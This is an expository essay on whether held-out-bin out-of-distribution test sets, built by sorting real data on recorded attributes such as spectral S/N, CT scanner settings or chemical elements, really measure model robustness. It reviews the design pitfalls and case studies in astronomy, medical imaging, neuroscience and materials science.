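# Out-of-distribution test sets made by binning real data on a recorded attribute, and whether they measure robustness

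## What a binned test set is and what a drop in accuracy is taken to prove

A machine-learning model learns from a set of examples, and researchers judge it by how well it does on examples it has not seen. Usually they shuffle a dataset at random, train on one part and test on the other. Both parts then follow the same distribution, meaning that each combination of input and label is about as common in one part as in the other. Statisticians write this distribution as P(X,Y), where X is the input and Y is the label. A test set is out-of-distribution when its distribution, P_test(X,Y), differs from the training distribution, P_train(X,Y).

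Researchers want such tests because high scores on random splits have often been a poor guide to performance on other data. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues, 2022) reviews 449 papers on language processing and describes many studies in which models with excellent scores on random splits failed on other data, such as texts of another genre or topic. But collecting and labelling a different kind of data costs money. It is cheaper to take an existing real dataset, sort it by something recorded about each example, and test on one end of the range.

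A recorded attribute is a variable stored with each example or computed from it, such as the slice thickness of a medical scan or the contrast of a photograph. Examples are sorted by this attribute into bins, and each bin is the set of examples whose attribute falls in a given range. Astronomers often use the signal-to-noise ratio (S/N), which is the strength of the measured signal divided by the size of its random error.

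Suppose a model uses telescope spectra, which record how bright an object is at each wavelength, to classify each object as a star, a galaxy or a quasar (the very bright core of a distant galaxy). It is right 92% of the time on spectra with a signal-to-noise ratio (S/N) above 20, and 74% of the time on spectra with an S/N below 20. This example is invented, but astronomers do run tests of this kind. *Lux* (2025), for instance, presents a model that infers the properties of stars from their spectra, and tests it on 5,000 red giants with S/N between 30 and 60. That is lower than in the training data, but a coming survey of about three million stars should deliver spectra of about that quality.

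### Reporting by bin and holding a bin out

Two different experiments could have produced the 92% and the 74%, and a reader cannot tell which one did from the numbers alone. Madras and Zemel (2021), in *Identifying and Benchmarking Natural Out-of-Context Prediction Problems*, give a general recipe that covers both. The designer picks auxiliary information about the examples, chooses a yes-or-no criterion on it, and restricts the test set to the examples that meet the criterion. Optionally, the designer also restricts the training set to the examples that do not meet it.

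Without the optional step, the experiment is a sliced evaluation, in which the model trains on all bins and the researcher reports its accuracy for each bin. Barton, Sahlén and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian classification of astronomical spectra with class uncertainties*, did this with a real classifier similar to the invented one. They trained it on spectra of 13 kinds of object, across the whole range of S/N, and plotted its accuracy on the test set against S/N. Accuracy was lowest at an S/N of about 5 and levelled out above about 40, where their best model was right more than 96% of the time.

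The optional step makes this a held-out-bin evaluation, in which the model trains on some bins and is tested on a bin left out of its training data. The accuracy drop is then its accuracy on held-out examples from the training bins minus its accuracy on the test bin, which is 18 percentage points in the invented case.

Only a held-out bin tests the model on a range absent from training. In a sliced evaluation, the classifier has trained on labelled weak spectra and could have learned how noise affects them. A score of 74% on the weak bin may be disappointing, but it measures accuracy under familiar conditions. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2021), a collection of ten datasets with real-world shifts, treats the training distribution as a weighted mixture of domains. If each bin is treated as a domain, the weak bin has a positive weight in the training mixture in a sliced evaluation and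 a weight of zero in a held-out-bin evaluation. A bin that is present in training but very rare falls between these two cases.

A single paper can use both designs. *Automated quasar continuum estimation using neural networks* (2025) is about networks that reconstruct a quasar's continuum, the smooth light it would show without absorption by gas along the way. One appendix gives the error at each S/N for networks trained with no S/N cut. Only the other appendix tests networks on unseen conditions, by moving all spectra below an S/N threshold from the training set to the test set. The paper concludes from this second test that one family of networks, the autoencoders, can apply what they learned from clean spectra to noisy ones.

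### Three ways the data can change

Researchers sort differences between training and test data by which part of the distribution changes. P(X) is the distribution of inputs, P(Y) gives the proportions of the classes, and P(Y|X) gives the probability of each label for a given input.

- Covariate shift: P_train(X) ≠ P_test(X), but P_train(Y|X) = P_test(Y|X). The spectra look different, yet any particular spectrum would have the same chance of being a galaxy in either set.
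- Label shift: P_train(Y) ≠ P_test(Y), but P_train(X|Y) = P_test(X|Y). Galaxies are more common in one set, while the galaxies themselves look the same in both.
- Concept shift: P_train(Y|X) ≠ P_test(Y|X), with P(X) the same in the simplest case. Identical spectra get different labels, perhaps because two teams of astronomers drew the border between two classes in different places.

The names are not quite settled. Hupkes and colleagues use "label shift" for what most others call concept shift.

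These are pure cases, and they overlap. As a table in *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) shows, label shift also changes P(Y|X). For example, an ambiguous spectrum is more likely to be a galaxy where galaxies are common. Covariate shift may or may not change the class proportions. Most researchers who hold out a bin have covariate shift in mind. In *CURE-OOD*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict the survival of cancer patients from CT scans with 2 mm slices and tested them on scans with 2.5 mm slices. They did the same with three other scanner settings, found that performance generally fell, and attributed the drop to covariate shift.

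### Two questions behind one number

Suppose the weak spectra really were held out. An observatory that plans to use the classifier might use the 74% to estimate how many of its weak spectra will get the right label, while a researcher who studies generalisation might use it to judge whether the classifier can cope with conditions it was not trained on.

The observatory needs only a representative sample. If the test set holds 1,000 weak spectra picked at random from the kind the telescope will deliver, the true accuracy is probably within about three points of 74%, and the observatory doesn't need to know why it isn't higher. Sperrin, Riley and colleagues (2022) argue in *Targeted validation* that medical prediction models should be tested on data that match the population and setting in which doctors will use them, and that a model is only ever "validated for" that population and setting,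 never valid in general. When the sample doesn't match, reweighting the results can sometimes correct for this. Barton and colleagues tested on equal numbers of each class, although the classes are not equally common in the sky. Reweighting their best model's results to the estimated real proportions lowered its accuracy from 92.6% to 92.0%.

Alpers and Westphal (2026), in *An estimand framework to guide model and algorithm validation in predictive modelling*, separate reproducibility, which is performance on new cases from the same population, from transferability, which is performance in a different one. They want researchers to state which of the two they want to measure before splitting the data, because that determines how to split it. In their example, models that predicted deaths after a stroke did slightly worse in a country left out of training. The area under the curve, which measures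 how well a model ranks patients by risk, was lower by 0.012, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.051 lower to 0.028 higher.

A measure of transferability is only a score, though. Calling the classifier not robust adds the claim that it scores low on weak spectra because it never trained on any. Robustness in this sense means doing nearly as well on an unseen bin as a comparable model that did train on it. Many papers make this claim from the score alone. Madan, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Out-of-Distribution Generalization Capabilities of DNN-based Encoding Models*, used image-recognition networks to predict how neurons in the visual cortex of monkeys respond to pictures. They sorted the pictures by contrast, hue, saturation, intensity or colour temperature and held out the top quarter. Prediction quality on those pictures was between 20% and 66% of its usual level, and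 they concluded that the models "generalize poorly". Hupkes and colleagues describe a class of studies that go further and take such failures as proof that a model never learned the intended task.

### The argument from the drop to the verdict

Concluding "not robust" from an 18-point drop depends on five premises, which papers seldom state together. The first four link the drop to the missing training data. The fifth generalizes the result beyond one classifier and one split.

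1. The bin is new to the model. A held-out-bin evaluation seems to secure this by construction, since no spectrum with an S/N below 20 was in the training set. Strictly, the premise asks for a little more. The weak spectra must also lie outside the support of the training distribution, the region of input space in which it has examples, so that an unseen range of the attribute means unseen kinds of input.

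2. The bin is no harder in itself. Had the classifier trained on weak spectra too, it would have scored about 92% on them; in other words the attainable accuracy, the best that any classifier could reach with the information in the inputs, is about the same in both bins. The premise is most natural where the held-out end of the range is not the degraded end. In two of the four splits that Zhao and colleagues made, the unseen scans had longer exposures or higher tube currents, which generally make for cleaner images. A reference model, meaning a comparable model that did train on the test bin, offers a check: in *Classifying spectra of emission-line regions with neural networks* (2025), a network trained at an S/N of 100 scored 0.56 (out of 1) on spectra with an S/N of 20, against 0.82 for one trained at 20.

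3. Nothing else that affects accuracy changes with the attribute. The weak bin should contain the same mix of objects as the strong one, observed with the same instruments and labelled with the same care, or else differ only in ways that do not matter to the classifier. Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026), in *ControlledShifts*, who re-split a dataset of traffic scenes to test models that predict how road users will move, give the reason for believing this. All the scenes come from one dataset, so format and quality stay fixed, "making the induced shift the only variation". *REFORM-3D* (2026), a framework for evaluating models of medical scans, does not rely on the premise. Different bins contain different scans, so it counts them only as observational support and rests its main claim on synthetic shifts, in which the experimenter alters copies of the same scan.

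4. The attribute is measured well enough to sort by. A spectrum in the weak bin must really be weak. For some attributes this is hardly in doubt: a scanner stores its slice thickness as a setting, and software computes the contrast of an image from the image itself. S/N is an estimate, because somebody has to work out how large the random error is. It also varies along a spectrum, so the number used for sorting is often a median. The premise allows for some error of this kind, as long as the errors are small next to the distance between the bins or affect few of the examples.

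5. The result says something about models beyond this one split. "Not robust" is a description of the classifier, or even of the method that produced it, and people expect it to hold for other cut-offs and perhaps for other kinds of degradation. Breadth is the usual support. Madan and colleagues found drops with eight networks and five attributes, and with the bottom quarter held out as well as the top. Navarro and colleagues average each model's results over three different shifts into one robustness score. Others draw the line closer in. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) would keep claims of robustness to the conditions actually evaluated. *Object-independent evaluation of small-data astronomical image classifiers* (2026) applies a similar limit to good results: high accuracy on objects absent from training is evidence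 of generalisation within that collection of images, but does not by itself show that a model learned the shapes astronomers meant it to learn.

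## How such test sets are built from recorded attributes

To build a held-out-bin test, a designer chooses an attribute, drops the examples with no recorded value for it and sets the cut-offs between bins. The designer should also leave a gap between the training and test ranges, keep all examples of the same patient or object on one side of the split, reserve some examples from the training bins as a comparison test set and make the test sets the same size. Many published test sets were built without at least one of these steps, and most of them can change the size of the accuracy drop.

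### Choosing the attribute and the cut-offs

The attributes used to build these test sets include slice thickness, contrast and the signal-to-noise ratio of sky-survey spectra. For ImageNet-v2, a newer test set for image recognition, the attribute is how often human annotators picked an image as an example of its class. Attributes can also be non-numeric. For example, materials scientists hold out every compound that contains a chosen element.

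Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, explain how they chose the attributes on which to split their data. They were testing whether people working with an AI do better than the AI alone, and they needed some cases on which the AI would perform poorly. Two of their three datasets describe criminal defendants, and the task is to predict who will reoffend or break the terms of their release. The third consists of online biographies, from which the model predicts a person's profession. An attribute had to make sense to a person, which ruled out the number of punctuation marks in a biography. The AI's accuracy also had to differ between the two sides of the split, and the attribute's values had to be spread smoothly over the examples. They chose age for the defendants and length for the biographies.

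The second condition suited their purpose, but it would spoil a measurement of robustness. They rejected gender in one of the defendant datasets because it made a difference of only one percentage point. They then compared three ways of dividing the ages, and also five random seeds, each time keeping the one with the largest gap. The resulting accuracy drops, about 10 points for defendants and 7 for biographies, are therefore close to the largest they could have found. People also did worse on the younger defendants, which suggests that part of the drop would remain even for a model trained on younger defendants. Anyone measuring robustness should fix the attribute and the cut-offs before looking at any accuracies.

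The third condition is that not too many examples share the same value of the attribute. One of the datasets gives each defendant's number of prior convictions, and Liu and colleagues began by sorting the defendants into ten bins of equal size. So many had no prior convictions that they filled the two lowest bins. Training on one of these bins and testing on the other would have produced no shift, because everyone in both had the same value. Prior arrests had the same problem at the other end of the scale, where a great many defendants had the value 10. A designer can keep tied examples together, but here that would have put nearly half the data on one side of the split. Age was spread more evenly, and Liu and colleagues trained on defendants aged 25 or over and tested on younger ones.

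A cut-off can be a quantile or a physical threshold. A quantile fixes the share of examples on each side, but its meaning depends on the dataset. In their study of monkeys' visual neurons, Madan and colleagues computed percentiles separately for each recording session, so the same picture could count as high-contrast in one session and not in another. A threshold such as an S/N of 20 means the same thing in every dataset, and an observatory can look up which of its spectra fall below it, but it may leave very few examples on one side. Park, Hong and colleagues (2021) had this problem in *Natural Attribute-based Shift Detection* when they sorted photographs of faces by age. They merged ages that had fewer than 200 photographs until each group reached 200, so some of their bins cover a single year of age and others cover several.

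Examples with no recorded value have to be removed before the data is binned. Software may store a missing slice thickness as zero, which would put the scan in the thinnest bin. A scan of unknown thickness in the training set may also be of the kind that the test is meant to withhold. Zhao and colleagues, who predicted the survival of cancer patients from CT scans, excluded scans that lacked the setting in question. They also did not use X-ray tube voltage, because every scan in the collection had the same value. But if one hospital rarely recorded a setting, excluding the scans that lack it leaves little evidence about how the model performs on that hospital's patients.

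### Separating the training data from the test data

A spectrum with an S/N of 19.9 is nearly identical to one with an S/N of 20.1. If many examples lie close to the cut-off, much of the test set closely resembles the training data, and the measured drop in accuracy is too small. Errors in the attribute make this worse because they move examples across the cut-off in both directions. The remedy is to discard the examples near the cut-off. Madan and colleagues did this in one group of splits, where they sorted pictures by similarity to a randomly chosen picture. They trained on the most similar 80%, discarded the next 10% and tested on the remaining 10%. They left no such gap when they sorted by contrast or colour.

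The next step is to keep everything that belongs to one patient or object on the same side of the split. If a patient has had one scan with thin slices and another with thick slices, a model trained on the first may recognise the patient in the second, which again makes the measured drop too small. Repeats within the training bins enlarge the drop, because they raise the score on the in-distribution test set. This may have happened with the defendants. To protect privacy in one dataset, Liu and colleagues kept only people whose recorded features exactly matched those of at least two others. They used 70% of the older defendants for training, so at least 91% of the older defendants in the test set should have had an exact match in the training set. The younger defendants could have none, because age is one of the features. A linear model like theirs can memorise little about individuals, so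 the effect was probably small, but a large neural network might have benefited a good deal from the matches.

A smaller test set gives a noisier estimate of accuracy, but not one that is higher or lower on average. With 100 examples and a true accuracy of 74%, chance can move the result by about nine points either way. Test sets of equal size make the two scores about equally precise, and equal class proportions keep a change in the mix of classes from being mistaken for an effect of the attribute. Park and colleagues, for example, took 1,500 positive and 1,500 negative book reviews from each year after 2005. A comparison model should also be trained on as many examples as the model with the held-out bin, because holding out a bin leaves less training data, which can lower accuracy everywhere.

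Finally, the designer reserves some examples from the training bins as an in-distribution test set. Without it, results on the new bin can only be compared with results on examples the model was trained on, so even a model that handles the new bin as well as unseen examples from the training bins will seem to get worse. The designer should also reserve a further share of the training bins for tuning, because a researcher who chooses a model's settings by how well they work on the held-out bin is using that bin for training.

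### The same photographs under two criteria

Madras and Zemel's general recipe uses auxiliary information C and a criterion φ(C), which equals 1 for the examples that go into the test set. For the invented telescope spectra, C is the S/N, and φ(C) = 1 when C is below 20. Madras and Zemel show that several earlier benchmarks can be described the same way. C is the date of a satellite image in one, the camera that took a wildlife photograph in another, and the error that a group of existing models made on the image in a third, which makes that test set hard by construction.

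They then used the recipe to build two kinds of test set, which they call NOOCh, from one collection of photographs of everyday scenes. The task is to say whether a given object, such as a cow, is in the picture. A hard positive shows the object in an unusual context, and a hard negative shows the usual context without the object. The two criteria differ in what they count as context:

- The first uses the outlines that annotators drew around everything in each picture. It looks for things that often appear together with the object and take up more of the picture, such as grass for cows. A cow without grass is a hard positive, and grass without a cow is a hard negative.
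- The second uses captions. It measures how similar a picture's captions are to the average caption of training pictures that contain the object. A cow picture with untypical captions is a hard positive, and a picture with typical captions but no cow is a hard negative.

The two criteria classify some pictures differently. A picture of cows standing on pavement is a hard positive under the first criterion only, because it has no grass but is plainly about cows. A picture of a giraffe with cows on the grass behind it is a hard positive under the second only.

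Madras and Zemel compared nine training methods on twelve objects, using the area under the curve, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. Under the first criterion, ordinary training averaged 0.865, and group DRO, which minimises the error on whichever group of training examples has the highest error, averaged 0.911. Under the second criterion, the averages were 0.826 and 0.849, so group DRO's advantage was half as large. For fire hydrants, group DRO was ahead by 0.033 under the first criterion but behind by 0.017 under the second. On Waterbirds, an older test made by pasting birds onto backgrounds of land or water, group DRO was ahead by 0.238.

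The likely reason is that group DRO requires a group label for each training example. Madras and Zemel formed the groups from the object and its strongest context cue, for example cows with and without grass. The first criterion uses nearly the same information to pick the test examples, and in Waterbirds it uses exactly the same information. A test set can therefore favour a method simply because both are based on the same attribute.

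Two features of the design limit how far these results apply to held-out bins. Madras and Zemel left the hard examples in the training data, so these are sliced evaluations. They also chose the twelve objects on which the first criterion raised the models' error most, which may exaggerate how hard that criterion is in general. But the main result, that the choice of criterion can change which method looks best, does not depend on either feature.

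### Fifteen splits for each recording session

Madan and colleagues apply quantile cut-offs on a large scale in their dataset, MacaqueITBench. Electrodes in the visual cortex of seven monkeys recorded responses to 8,233 different photographs over 109 sessions. A network that others had trained on images turns each photograph into a list of numbers, and a linear regression, the only part fitted to the monkeys' data, predicts each neuron's firing rate from that list. A held-out photograph is new to the regression, but the network may well have been trained on millions of similar pictures, as Madan and colleagues acknowledge.

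For each session they computed five attributes of every photograph and held out three ranges of each attribute, giving fifteen splits. The high and low hold-outs are the top and bottom quarters. The middle hold-out runs from the 42.5th percentile to the 62.5th according to the main text, or to the 67.5th according to the supplement. As a baseline, they trained another regression on a random 75% of the photographs and tested it on the remaining 25%.

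The score is the squared correlation, across the test pictures, between a neuron's predicted and actual responses, divided by a ceiling that reflects how consistently the neuron responds when the monkey sees the same picture again. The published ratios are the score on the held-out pictures divided by the baseline score. When the held-out pictures were those with high values of an attribute, the best ratio was 0.66, from the CLIP network on pictures with a high colour temperature, and the worst was 0.2, from a vision transformer on highly saturated pictures.

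The middle hold-outs also gave ratios below 1, which is a little surprising because the regression had trained on pictures with less contrast and on pictures with more, so it only had to interpolate. Something other than unfamiliar contrast may also lower the score. Hue is an odd case too, because the usual colour models treat it as an angle, with red at both ends of the scale. Removing the top quarter therefore may not remove all the reddish pictures.

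Madan and colleagues explain the drops by distance. For each test picture they find the most similar training picture and then average these distances over the test set:

D = (1/n) Σᵢ minₖ d(test picture i, training picture k)

Here n is the number of test pictures, and d is the cosine distance, which is 0 when two pictures' lists of numbers point in the same direction and grows as the directions diverge. Over all fifteen splits and 109 sessions, the rank correlation between D and the prediction score was −0.45, so the models tended to do worse when the test pictures were further from anything in the training set. The paper calls the distance a "strong predictor", which seems generous, since a correlation of that size means that distance accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in the ranks.

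### Whether a less varied bin could lower the score by itself

A correlation depends on how much the examples differ from one another, as well as on how good the predictions are. Suppose the predictions have variance V, and the errors have variance E and are unrelated to the predictions. The squared correlation is then V / (V + E). If V and E are both 1, it is 0.5. In a bin where the predictions have half the variance and the errors are just as large, it is 0.5 / 1.5, or 0.33. The ratio of the second value to the first is 0.67, about the same as the best ratio in MacaqueITBench, even though the predictions are no less accurate.

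Statisticians call this range restriction, a familiar problem in research on university admissions. *Range restriction, admissions criteria, and correlation studies of standardized tests* (2017) used simulations to show that the correlation between students' characteristics and their later performance depends as much on how the university selected them as on any causal relation. *Beyond Correlation* (2024) found a similar effect with software that rates the quality of speech recordings. The correlations between the software's ratings and those of human listeners changed considerably when the comparison covered only part of the rating scale.

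So the score of Madan and colleagues could fall merely because a bin has less variety. The effect may be smaller than in the admissions and speech examples, where the selection acts directly on one of the two quantities being correlated, because contrast and saturation are only indirectly related to a neuron's firing rate. The formula also implies that, as long as the errors do not grow, the ratio can't be lower than the variance of the predictions in the bin divided by their variance in the baseline test set. For variety alone to produce a ratio of 0.2, the predictions would have to vary at least 80% less in the bin. Most of the recorded neurons are in the inferior temporal cortex, which responds mainly to objects and shapes, so a narrower range of saturation is unlikely to reduce the variance that much unless the highly saturated pictures also show few kinds of object. A ratio of 0.66 needs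 a reduction of only about a third, which is more plausible. I think restricted variety explains some of the milder drops but not the worst ones.

Dividing by the ceiling doesn't solve the problem, because even a ceiling computed separately for each bin corrects for the neuron's inconsistency and not for the model's errors. It would help to report the average squared error next to the correlation, and to score the baseline regression on only the high-contrast pictures in its own test set. That regression was trained on pictures of every contrast, so it could serve as a reference, and any lack of variety among the high-contrast pictures would lower its score too.

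### CT scans sorted by scanner setting

Zhao and colleagues built CURE-OOD from scans of 2,366 patients with head and neck cancer. They split the scans by each of four scanner settings in turn, always training on the larger group. For slice thickness, 1,614 scans had 2 mm slices and 752 had 2.5 mm slices. They drew 100 test cases at random from each group. They trained sixteen models, one for each pairing of a setting with one of four outcomes: death, and the cancer's return at the original site, in the surrounding region or further away.

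Their measure is the concordance index, the share of comparable pairs of patients that the model ranks correctly by risk. Random guessing gives 0.5. The last four columns show how much lower the index was on the unseen setting.

| Setting | Training scans | Test scans | Death | Original site | Region | Further away |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel spacing (mm) | 0.976–1.172 | 0.805–0.969 | 0.049 | 0.126 | 0.027 | 0.032 |
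| Exposure time (ms) | 1000 | 1831–2289 | 0.040 | 0.046 | 0.202 | 0.299 |
| Slice thickness (mm) | 2 | 2.5 | 0.001 | 0.051 | 0.163 | 0.046 |
| Tube current | 300 | 305–490 | 0.061 | 0.137 | 0.053 | 0.112 |

All sixteen models did worse on the unseen setting, which is hard to attribute to chance even though the comparisons share patients and so are not independent. The individual numbers are much less certain, because a pair of patients is comparable only if at least one of them had the event, and events were rare. The cancer returned in the surrounding region in 134 of the 2,366 patients, so a test set of 100 should contain about six such cases. Zhao and colleagues suggest that rarer outcomes show larger drops because scarce events make the models less robust. Scarce events also make the measurement noisier, and the largest drop seems to be an example. That model had an index of 0.89 on familiar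 scans, while the other three models for the same outcome scored between 0.71 and 0.76 on theirs. Measured from the average of those three, the drop would be about 0.14 instead of 0.30.

More test cases were available, at least for slice thickness. The split used 100 of the 752 thicker scans and left 652 unused. Testing on all 752 would have cut the random error on the unseen setting by a factor of nearly three. Alternatively, the unused scans could have helped train a reference model.

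The gaps between training and test values are also uneven. Exposure times nearly double from training to test, while the lowest tube current in the test range is only 5 units above the training value. How much this small gap matters depends on how many test scans lie near 305 and how many near 490. Zhao and colleagues also resampled all scans to a common resolution before training, which removes part of the difference in pixel spacing and slice thickness but not the accompanying differences in blur or noise.

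CURE-OOD tests both survival prediction and detection, meaning whether software can tell from a model's behaviour that a scan comes from an unseen setting. Zhao and colleagues tried nine existing detectors, mostly designed for classifiers, and many did no better than guessing. Some did worse because they treated familiar scans as the unfamiliar ones. Zhao and colleagues' own method adds up how far a patient's predicted risk lies above the training average over time. Its average scores for the four outcomes were between 0.56 and 0.59, where 0.5 is guessing. Because the sum keeps its sign, the method rates a patient with a high predicted risk as unusual whatever the scanner settings were.

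Park and colleagues had built attribute-based test sets for out-of-distribution detection five years earlier. They trained one classifier on faces of 26-year-olds and tested the detectors on younger faces, then trained another on book reviews from 2005 and tested the detectors on later reviews. The shift in their third dataset, X-rays of hands, is synthetic because they created it by changing the images' brightness. No detector they tried worked on all three datasets. Detectors based on low confidence caught the younger faces but missed the later reviews, and one based on distance from the training data did the reverse. They reported the classifiers' accuracy only on in-distribution data, so their results show whether the shifts can be detected but not whether they reduce accuracy.

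Zhao and colleagues measured both the drop in prediction performance and the success of their own detector for each of their sixteen models. The rank correlation between the two was 0.05. Some shifts were fairly easy to detect but barely affected the predictions, while others made them much worse and were hard to detect.

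## Whether the held-out bin is new to the model

A cut-off at an S/N of 20 keeps every weak spectrum out of the training set, but the remaining spectra may still have stretches that are just as noisy. For example, a spectrum with a median S/N of 25 can have an S/N of 10 at its blue end, so training on such spectra exposes the network to plenty of noise. Whether the weak bin is new to the network therefore depends on how closely its spectra resemble the training spectra as inputs, and S/N is only a rough guide to that.

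Li, Rubungo and colleagues (2024), in *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials*, distinguish two kinds of out-of-distribution test set. A test set is statistically out-of-distribution if some attribute is distributed differently than in the training set. It is representationally out-of-distribution if its examples lie outside the region that the training examples occupy in the model's feature space. Every held-out bin meets the first definition by construction, but the first premise of the argument for "not robust" is true only if the bin also meets the second.

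### Measuring the overlap

The overlap of support is the share of the test distribution that falls inside the support of the training distribution:

overlap = P_test(X lies in the support of P_train)

An overlap of 1 means that the training data contains every kind of input found in the test bin, and an overlap of 0 means that it contains none of them. Taken literally, this definition is of little use for noisy data, because random noise could in principle turn any spectrum into any other, so no spectrum is strictly outside the training data's support. In practice, researchers check whether training examples are reasonably common near a test example, mainly in two ways.

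One way to check whether the held-out bin is new to the model is to measure the distance from each test example to the nearest training example. Madan and colleagues averaged these distances in their study of monkeys' visual neurons. To judge whether a distance is large, a researcher can compute the same distances for examples from the training bins that were left out of training. If 95% of those lie within a distance t of a training example, the share of test examples that also lie within t is an estimate of the overlap between the test bin and the training bins.

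Distance can mislead when the attribute is noise. Suppose a spectrum records brightness at 4,000 wavelengths, scaled so that the signal is about 1 at each, which makes the random error σ equal to 1 divided by the S/N. Two observations of the same object, with errors σ₁ and σ₂, are then typically this far apart:

distance ≈ √(4000 × (σ₁² + σ₂²))

The distance is 2.2 between two observations with an S/N of 40, 6.5 between one with an S/N of 40 and one with an S/N of 10, and 8.9 between two with an S/N of 10. A weak spectrum would therefore count as new when compared with a training set of strong ones, but adding weak spectra to that set would not bring it any closer to its nearest neighbour, because the distance comes from the noise. Measuring distance between features that a trained network extracts may help, since such features can filter out noise, but whether a spectrum counts as new then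 depends on the network.

The other way is to train a classifier to tell training examples from test examples. Given equal numbers of each, an ideal classifier would assign an input x this probability of coming from the test set:

c(x) = p_test(x) / (p_test(x) + p_train(x))

p_test and p_train are the densities of the two distributions at x. The odds, c/(1 − c), are how many times more common an input like x is in the test bin than in training. We can also use them to compare accuracy on the inputs that both sets share. The closer the classifier's area under the curve is to 1 on examples it wasn't trained on, the better it tells the two sets apart.

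A classifier may be able to separate two bins completely even when the difference between them hardly matters for the task. With 4,000 measurements, software can estimate the noise in a spectrum to within about 1%, so a good classifier could separate spectra with an S/N of 19 from those with an S/N of 21. That difference would hardly affect a network that sorts stars from galaxies.

### Over 700 tests on materials

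Li and colleagues looked for novelty on a large scale. Their models predict a material's formation energy, the energy absorbed or released when it forms from its elements. The data come from three databases of computed properties: JARVIS (76,000 entries), the Materials Project (146,000) and OQMD (about a million). In each task, they removed one group of materials from the training data and tested on that group. Some groups contained all materials with a given element, or with any element from one row or column of the periodic table. Others contained all crystals with a given kind of symmetry, defined at three levels of detail. They excluded groups with fewer than 200 materials, which left them with over 700 tasks.

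They compared five models. Random forests and XGBoost, which builds boosted decision trees, used chemical and structural descriptors. GMP, a neural network, used features of the electron density. ALIGNN, a graph neural network, represented the crystal as a network of atoms and bonds. LLM-Prop, a language model, took a text description of the crystal as input. They left LLM-Prop out of some comparisons because of the compute needed to train it.

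The main score is R², which is 1 minus the ratio of the sum of squared errors to the sum of squared deviations from the mean. It is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for a model that always predicts the mean, and negative for a model that does worse than that. Li and colleagues held out all materials containing a given element from the Materials Project, one element at a time. ALIGNN scored above 0.95 in 85% of these tasks and XGBoost in 68%, although neither had trained on any material containing the held-out element.

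Held-out symmetry groups were even easier to predict. ALIGNN scored above 0.95 in every task that left out a space group, the finest of the three levels. Li and colleagues point out that a slight distortion can turn a cubic crystal into a tetragonal one, so removing all cubic crystals leaves many near-copies in the training data. They then grouped crystals by overall structural similarity, which should remove the near-copies too. ALIGNN still scored above 0.95 on all of these groups but one, where it scored 0.86.

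The models clearly remain useful for elements they have never seen, but a model could pass the R² threshold of 0.95 and still have a considerable transfer gap. On a random split of the Materials Project, ALIGNN had an R² of 0.996, which leaves 0.4% of the variance unexplained. An R² of 0.95 leaves 5%, over twelve times as much. If energies vary about as widely in the left-out group as in the whole dataset, ALIGNN's typical error at the threshold would be about 3.5 times as large as on the random split. XGBoost scored 0.979 on the random split, so its error at the threshold would be only about 1.5 times as large.

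### Where the models failed

The worst results were mostly for nonmetals, especially hydrogen, fluorine and oxygen. For hydrogen and fluorine, R² could be negative. The errors were systematic. ALIGNN overestimated the energies of hydrogen and oxygen compounds, but its predictions still correlated with the true values (0.7 and 0.9, respectively), so it could rank these materials fairly well. The amount of training data left after removing an element correlated only weakly with the result (a rank correlation of −0.2). Li and colleagues also trained a second model to correct the errors of the first. For hydrogen, fluorine and oxygen, the corrections depended mainly on chemical composition and much less on crystal structure, which suggests that the chemistry of these elements is hard to predict from that of others.

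A single left-out group can contain both materials close to the training data and materials far from it. To see whether left-out materials were new to the models, Li and colleagues used UMAP to project the features onto a plane, then estimated the density of the training data around each test material. They counted a material as covered if that density was above a fixed threshold. When they left out magnesium from JARVIS, 76% of the magnesium compounds were covered, and R² was much lower for the rest. When they left out oxygen, only 13% of the oxygen compounds were covered. R² was above 0.9 for those and close to 0 for the rest.

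The analysis also bears on a disputed earlier claim that a large network trained on materials with up to four elements showed an emergent ability by succeeding on materials with five or more. Li and colleagues found that 92% of the materials with five or more elements were covered. In their own test, ALIGNN's error was lower on these materials than on unseen materials of the kind it was trained on.

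Using ALIGNN's own features to explain ALIGNN's failures is somewhat circular, since a network that handles hydrogen compounds badly may for that reason place them far from everything else. A projection onto two dimensions also distorts distances. XGBoost avoids the circularity because its descriptors are fixed before training. When Li and colleagues left out the entire fifth row of the periodic table, those descriptors put 93% of the test materials inside the covered region, and the predictions were good. Even there, coverage predicted errors only on average, and individual materials in dense regions could still have large errors.

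The same held-out group can be new to one model but not to another, depending on how each represents its inputs. On a random split of the Materials Project, the language model LLM-Prop did about as well as XGBoost, but it was the worst model in most of the tasks that left an element out of training. Li and colleagues suggest that this is because the other models describe an atom by properties such as its electronegativity and its place in the periodic table. In those descriptions, an element missing from training resembles its neighbours. A language model processes the element's symbol as a word, and if that word was missing from its training text, the model may have learned nothing about the element.

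More training usually helped when the training data covered the left-out group, but did little or did harm when it didn't. On materials with five or more elements, ALIGNN's error fell steadily as the training set grew. On fluorine compounds, enlarging the training set from 100 to 100,000 materials made already poor predictions worse. In OQMD, going from 10,000 to a million materials without hydrogen increased the error on hydrogen compounds fivefold. The model trained on the smaller set overestimated some values and underestimated others, while the one trained on the larger set consistently overestimated. Longer training had a similar effect. XGBoost's error on fluorine compounds fell for about 20 rounds of training and then rose, while its error on familiar materials kept falling.

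Learning curves like these could also help check whether a held-out bin is new to the model, without the need to choose a distance or projection. If accuracy on weak spectra keeps rising as the training set gains more strong spectra, the network is probably learning something that applies to both.

### A bin that was new

An earlier study by some of the same researchers found a test set that was largely new to the models. In *A critical examination of robustness and generalizability of machine learning prediction*, Li, DeCost and colleagues (2022) tested models trained on the 2018 version of the Materials Project using alloys added by 2021, in effect binning the data by date. ALIGNN's average error on these alloys was 13.5 times its error on a random test set from 2018. For XGBoost, the ratio was 3.2.

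The recorded attributes were a poor guide to which alloys ALIGNN would predict badly. The 2018 data held only 15 alloys from one space group and 4 from another, yet ALIGNN predicted the 538 new alloys in the first group well and the 1,045 in the second reasonably well. The large errors were mainly in a third space group. In a projection of 90 descriptors, most of the badly predicted alloys formed a cluster away from the training alloys. They had strongly distorted lattices and few neighbours around each atom.

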